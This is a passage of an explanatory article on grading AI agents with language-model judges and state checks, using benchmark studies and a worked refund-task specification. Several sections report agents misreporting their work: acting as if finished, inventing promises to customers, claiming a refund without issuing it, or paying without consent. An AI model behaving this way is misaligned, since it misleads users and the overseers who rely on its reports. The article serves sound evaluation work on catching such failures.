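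Other requirements concern the meaning of what the agent says. For example, Microsoft's hotel agent has to tell the guest that a quiet room isn't guaranteed, and it can say this in far more ways than a string search could cover.

A language-model judge is also easier to set up, because it needs little more than a prompt. AppWorld's simulated apps and tests took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code, according to *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026).

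### One set-up, 23 scores

LiveMCPBench's judge returns a single verdict after reading the task, the trajectory, the tool descriptions and a list of key points, which are what the agent must do to succeed. Students wrote the key points, and other students checked them.

Mo and colleagues compared several judges' verdicts with human verdicts on runs by two Claude models. DeepSeek-V3, the default judge, agreed with people on 79% of the runs. In 45% of the disagreements, the agent wrongly acted as if it had finished the task or had information it lacked, and the judge accepted this. Replacing DeepSeek-V3 with another judge barely changed the ranking of 12 models but lowered every score by 1 to 13 points.

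Vaghasiya and colleagues then ran the same 95-task configuration 23 times. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. They apparently used the version of the benchmark in *openbench*, a general evaluation package, which differs from the evaluator that Mo and colleagues describe. By default, it grades each run in two steps:

1. A language model reads the task and writes a new list of key points.
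2. GPT-4.1 mini reads the trajectory and the final answer, and decides whether they satisfy that list.

The pipeline uses the human-written steps only if the first step fails. New lists make the score harder to repeat. In Dana's shop, one list might require the agent to confirm the refund with her and the next might not, so the same run could fail on Monday and pass on Tuesday. New lists aren't necessarily worse on average, since most judges in Mo and colleagues' test agreed with people more often when a model had written the key points.

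The 18.9-point spread doesn't measure the judge's inconsistency alone, because the agent also produced new trajectories each time. If each verdict were an independent draw with a 69.4% chance of success, the standard deviation of the score would be

√(0.694 × 0.306 / 95) ≈ 4.7 points

and differences in difficulty between tasks would make it smaller. The observed 5.4 points is at least as large, although with 23 runs the excess could be chance. Either the verdicts on most tasks were uncertain, or something affected many tasks in the same run, such as an online service that was down.

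Whatever the cause, two runs of this agent would differ by more than 7.6 points about a third of the time. Eight of the 12 models in Mo and colleagues' results scored within 9.5 points of each other. If their pipeline varied as much, one run per model wouldn't be enough to rank those eight.

To measure how much of the variation in scores comes from the judge, a tester has to grade the same trajectories twice. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) did this on 50 tasks and found that two runs of a judge differed on 3.3% of 941 decisions. Each run also differed from a human's decisions at about that rate. A judge with fixed criteria can evidently be fairly consistent, although the differences between runs moved one of the benchmark's completion scores from 28% to 30%.

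### What the judge sees and what it checks

Consistent verdicts are of little use if the judge can't detect the mistake. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested judges on a refund desk much like Dana's shop, where the agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy and check eligibility before paying. A script produced correct runs, and a program then made faulty ones by changing one step in a copy of a run and replaying the calls. The test set had 300 faulty runs and 100 correct ones.

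In 200 of the faulty runs, the agent's reply was identical to the one in the matching correct run. For example, the agent might refund the right amount without checking eligibility. A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. That looks like partial detection, but the judge flagged the matching correct runs just as often. Mohammadi measures the difference:

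Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their matching correct runs flagged

Here Δ was zero. It must be zero on average for any judge that sees only the request and the reply, however capable the model, because both runs look the same to it.

MCP-Atlas uses a language-model judge that, according to Scale AI, reads the task, the agent's final answer and one expected claim at a time. The judge scores each claim 0, 0.5 or 1, and the run passes if the average is at least 0.75. This method can test whether the agent found the right information, but not whether it changed a record it shouldn't have touched.

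When the same judge in Mohammadi's experiment was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of those faults and none of the 100 correct runs. The true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if only 5% of real runs contained a fault, about 40% of the judge's warnings would be false.

The step-by-step judge was much worse at checking the reply. In 50 runs, the agent followed the procedure and then added an invented promise, such as telling the customer that it had cancelled a subscription. The judge caught one wording all eight times, but caught the other three in only one of 42 runs. The judge was Qwen2.5-14B, an old and fairly small model, and a current one would probably do better. The results still suggest asking the judge about the reply separately.

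Having several judges vote doesn't help much when they tend to make the same mistakes. Taking the majority of three samples from Mohammadi's judge tripled the cost without a measurable gain. In LiveMCPBench, the majority vote of ten different models agreed with human judgments on 77.9% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs, compared with 81.1% for the best single judge.

A judge's verdicts can also change even when its prompt and input stay the same. Mohammadi took the judge that read only the reply and reran it on newer serving software, with randomness turned off both times. It repeated 289 of its 400 decisions. A tester who wants to compare scores over time should therefore record the serving software as well as the model.

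Giving the judge a reference solution doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) had six judges score tool calls for 3,808 synthetic tasks, with and without the reference, and compared their scores with a program's. Without the reference, every judge's agreement with the program was between 77% and 82% on the most vaguely worded requests. The reference lowered the overall agreement of two of the strongest judges, by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

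Some of the shortfall in the 77–82% band, which Verma and colleagues call a ceiling, may come from the program used to check the judges. The program marks down any tool outside the reference solution, so a judge that accepts another valid plan disagrees with it. It also gives fractional scores such as 0.67, which a judge limited to 0, 0.5 and 1 can't match exactly.

### A model that infers the database

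In February 2026, Chuang and colleagues, who work at PayPal, proposed a way to keep the final-state check without building a database. They call it proxy state-based evaluation. Each test starts from a written scenario with the customer's goal, the facts the customer knows, the starting records, and the final records and behaviour expected of the agent. Language models do the rest:

1. When the agent calls a tool, a model plays the tool and returns a result that should fit the scenario and the current records.
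2. Another model, the state tracker, reads the whole trajectory so far and writes down what the records would now contain. A write changes them only if the tool reported success.
3. At the end, a judge compares the inferred records and the agent's messages with the scenario. It decides whether the agent met the goal and, if not, whether the agent or the simulated customer was at fault.
4. A separate judge looks for facts that the simulated tools or customer invented.

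For Dana's refund, the tracker would read the successful call to issue_refund and record a $59.90 refund to her card. If the agent also refunded the cable, the tracker would have to record that too, and the judge would have to classify it as unwanted.

The abstract reports that the judges agreed with human experts more than 90% of the time. The appendix gives the rate at which two experts and the judge all agreed, which was 82.7% for whether the agent met the goal and 94.7% for each of the two kinds of invented fact. These three figures average 90.7%, which may be where the abstract's figure comes from. The 82.7% matters most for grading agents, but it understates the judge's agreement with either expert alone, because any case where the experts disagreed with each other counts as a lack of agreement. The sample was only 50 conversations, and 82.7% of 50 isn't a whole number, so it's unclear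 exactly how the rate was calculated.

The state tracker also makes mistakes. Three people checked 50 of its updates and, by majority vote, judged 92% correct. One wrong update can affect the rest of the run, because the simulated tools read from the inferred records. When Chuang and colleagues used a weaker model as the tracker, the share of runs with invented tool results rose from 1.3% to 3.6%. Removing facts from the scenarios also led the tools and the customer to invent more.

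The score depends on which models run the simulation and judge the agent. GPT-5 met 85.8% of its goals in the default set-up, 75.8% when GPT-5 also ran the simulation and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, and 86.6% when Gemini filled every role except the agent's. The five agents in this comparison ranked in the same order in all three set-ups, so the method seems better suited to ranking agents than to estimating how often one succeeds.

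The inferred records also aren't independent evidence, because they come entirely from the trajectory, including the tools' success messages. That is harmless in a simulation with no other records, but on a real service, using the tracker would repeat MedAgentBench's error of relying on those messages. Testers who can read the database would do better to give the judge the actual changes, as *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) does.

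### When people can't agree on the label

Some questions are hard to answer even from a complete and accurate trajectory. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (October 2026), Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka audited programs that label agents' behaviour. These programs follow fixed rules and aren't language-model judges, but the audit shows how a plausible criterion can misdescribe a run.

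The agents solved arithmetic problems with a calculator that gave a wrong result 15% of the time. One detector recorded a verification whenever an agent repeated an earlier calculation. In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and the agent used 6 instead without comment. The agent had recovered from the error, but the detector recorded no verification.

More often, the detector reported verification that had not happened. It agreed with a human reviewer on 67 of 81 runs (83%), but the reviewer had found real verification in only six, so a detector that never reported any would have agreed on 75. The counts imply that the detector reported verification 16 times and was right four times. It often mistook an agent stuck in a loop for one checking its work.

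People had trouble with this label too. Two annotators who couldn't see the detector's labels agreed on 30 of 40 runs, a Cohen's kappa of 0.29 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A criterion such as "the agent verified the amount" will therefore cause disputes whoever applies it, while one such as "the agent read order 1182 before calling issue_refund" is much easier to settle.

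### State first, then a judge

A judge can also detect a problem that the grader then does not count. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. The automatic gate failed none of the 100 test conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them.

In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes describing problems with confirming an order or tracking the cart. But it could score only the customer's intent, personalisation and the brand's voice, and it filed 113 of the 114 notes under brand voice. The gate didn't use those scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or violated a fixed assertion. The one-in-five figure in the title therefore mainly measures how the company used its judge.

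Tool-Veritas, the benchmark that Vaghasiya and colleagues propose alongside their audit, gives each kind of check a defined role. After each turn, a program tests the required conditions on the stored data:

C_state(t) = g₁(s_t) × g₂(s_t) × … × g_m(s_t)

where s_t is the state after turn t, and each g is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Only if every condition holds does a language-model judge assess what the data can't show, such as whether the agent explained the result adequately. The judge can fail a run that met the conditions, but it can't rescue one that didn't. If a tool call fails, the agent gets a limited chance to correct it, and the benchmark reports success after a correction separately.

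Experts reviewed 420 runs (70 tasks for each of six models) and agreed with the benchmark's grade on 401 of them, or 95.5%. In the other 19, the benchmark wrongly marked a successful run as a failure.

| Model | Met the state conditions | Passed by the benchmark | Passed by the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| MiniMax M3 | 62 | 62 | 66 |
| GLM-5 | 63 | 62 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61 | 61 | 64 |
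| GPT-4o mini | 58 | 58 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 37 | 41 |

The judge rejected only two of the 348 runs that met the state conditions, so at least 17 of the 19 false failures must have come from the conditions. The 95.5% figure therefore reflects the conditions almost entirely, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether restricting a judge works.

Those errors distort the ranking. The experts passed a nearly equal number of runs for each of the top five models, between 64 and 66, while the benchmark's counts for the same five ranged from 58 to 66.

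The absence of false passes is encouraging, but experts marked only 55 runs as failures, and 29 of those came from Llama 3.1 8B, a weak model whose failures may be easy to detect. With no errors in 55 cases, the true rate of false passes among failed runs could still be about 6%.

Vaghasiya and colleagues compare Tool-Veritas's 95.5% agreement with experts to the agreement rates of 69–90% in their audit of other benchmarks. They acknowledge that this isn't a controlled comparison. The tasks and most of the models were different, and the same researchers designed Tool-Veritas and reported its agreement with experts. Most Tool-Veritas runs were also successful, so a grader that passed every run would have agreed with the experts 87% of the time. For a fairer comparison, independent researchers would need to apply both kinds of grader to the same runs.

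### Checking calls only where they matter

ThinkingBox, Microsoft's test system, divides the work similarly. For the quiet-room task, the program compares the complete final database with the correct one. The judge answers one yes-or-no question: does the reply tell the guest that the preference is subject to availability? The grader reads the results through functions the agent can't see.

Task authors can add a check on calls if a task requires or forbids a particular action. Otherwise, the agent may use any sequence of calls, so ThinkingBox would accept Dana's refund after either lookup. The task author has to notice which calls matter. If Dana's task author forgot to require identification, an agent could refund a stranger and pass.

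Assertions about the outcome can also be too narrow. Microsoft's example requires the booking to contain the exact text "Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines". An agent that wrote "Quiet room, far from the elevator and ice machine" would fail, even though the booking would serve the guest equally well. A tester could avoid this by giving the tool a fixed list of room preferences or by using the judge for that one field. Microsoft doesn't report how often experts agree with ThinkingBox's verdicts, so the case for its design rests on reasoning rather than a measured error rate.

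### A grading specification for Dana's refund

The specification below combines these ideas. The shop writes it before testing any agent, keeps it fixed, and reports four results for each run.

| Result | What must be true | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| State | Order 1182 has exactly one refund, for the headphones, of $59.90 to Dana's credit card. Nothing else has changed except record numbers, timestamps and logs. | A program that compares the database before and after |
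| Calls | Before the first refund, a successful lookup by email, or by name and postcode, returned Dana's account, and get_order returned order 1182. | A program that reads the calls and their results |
| Permission | The only successful write is one refund of the headphones to the credit card. Before it, the agent named the item, the amount and the card, and Dana agreed. | A program for the writes, a judge for the consent |
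| Communication | The agent told Dana how much she would get back and where the money would go, and none of its statements contradicts the records or the policy. | A judge |

Unlike SABENCH's program, this one counts identical writes separately. It accepts either lookup because the policy allows either. If the agent never attempts a write, the program marks Calls and Permission as not applicable, because counting them as passes would give credit to an agent that did nothing.

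For the question of consent, the program finds the first refund call and gives the judge only the messages before it. A "yes, thank you" after the refund then can't count as permission. The judge also receives the order record and answers two questions:

- Did the agent correctly state the item, the amount and the payment method?
- Did Dana then explicitly agree?

For Communication, the judge receives the whole conversation, the tool results, the policy and the final records. It answers separate questions about the amount, the destination and any false statement, and must quote the message that supports each answer so a person can check the answer quickly.

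Here is how seven runs would score:

| Run | State | Calls | Permission | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the policy | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Looks Dana up by name and postcode | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Refunds without asking | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Gets her agreement, refunds, then identifies her | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Also refunds the cable, and tells her so | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
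| Quotes $95.90 throughout, but refunds $59.90 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Says it issued the refund but makes no write call | Fail | Not applicable | Not applicable | Fail |

If the shop needs a single score, it can count a run as a pass only if all four results are passes. This task requires a refund, so a run marked "not applicable" has already failed on State. The combined score accumulates false failures from the four checks, so the shop should publish their separate rates next to it. These rates also show what to fix. An agent that often fails only on Permission may just need a clearer instruction to ask before it pays.

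Before relying on the grader, the shop should test it with edited runs, as Mohammadi did. Deleting Dana's agreement from a correct run should change only Permission, and deleting the account lookup should change only Calls. Replacing "$59.90" with "59 dollars and 90 cents" should change nothing. A tester also needs to call issue_refund directly with another customer's order number to check that the tool rejects it.

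The judge needs its own tests. The shop can run it twice on the same trajectories to see how often its answers change. Two people who haven't seen the judge's answers should then answer the same questions for a random sample of runs, including some that the judge passed. If the two people often disagree about whether Dana consented, the shop has to define consent more precisely before it can conclude that the judge is at fault.
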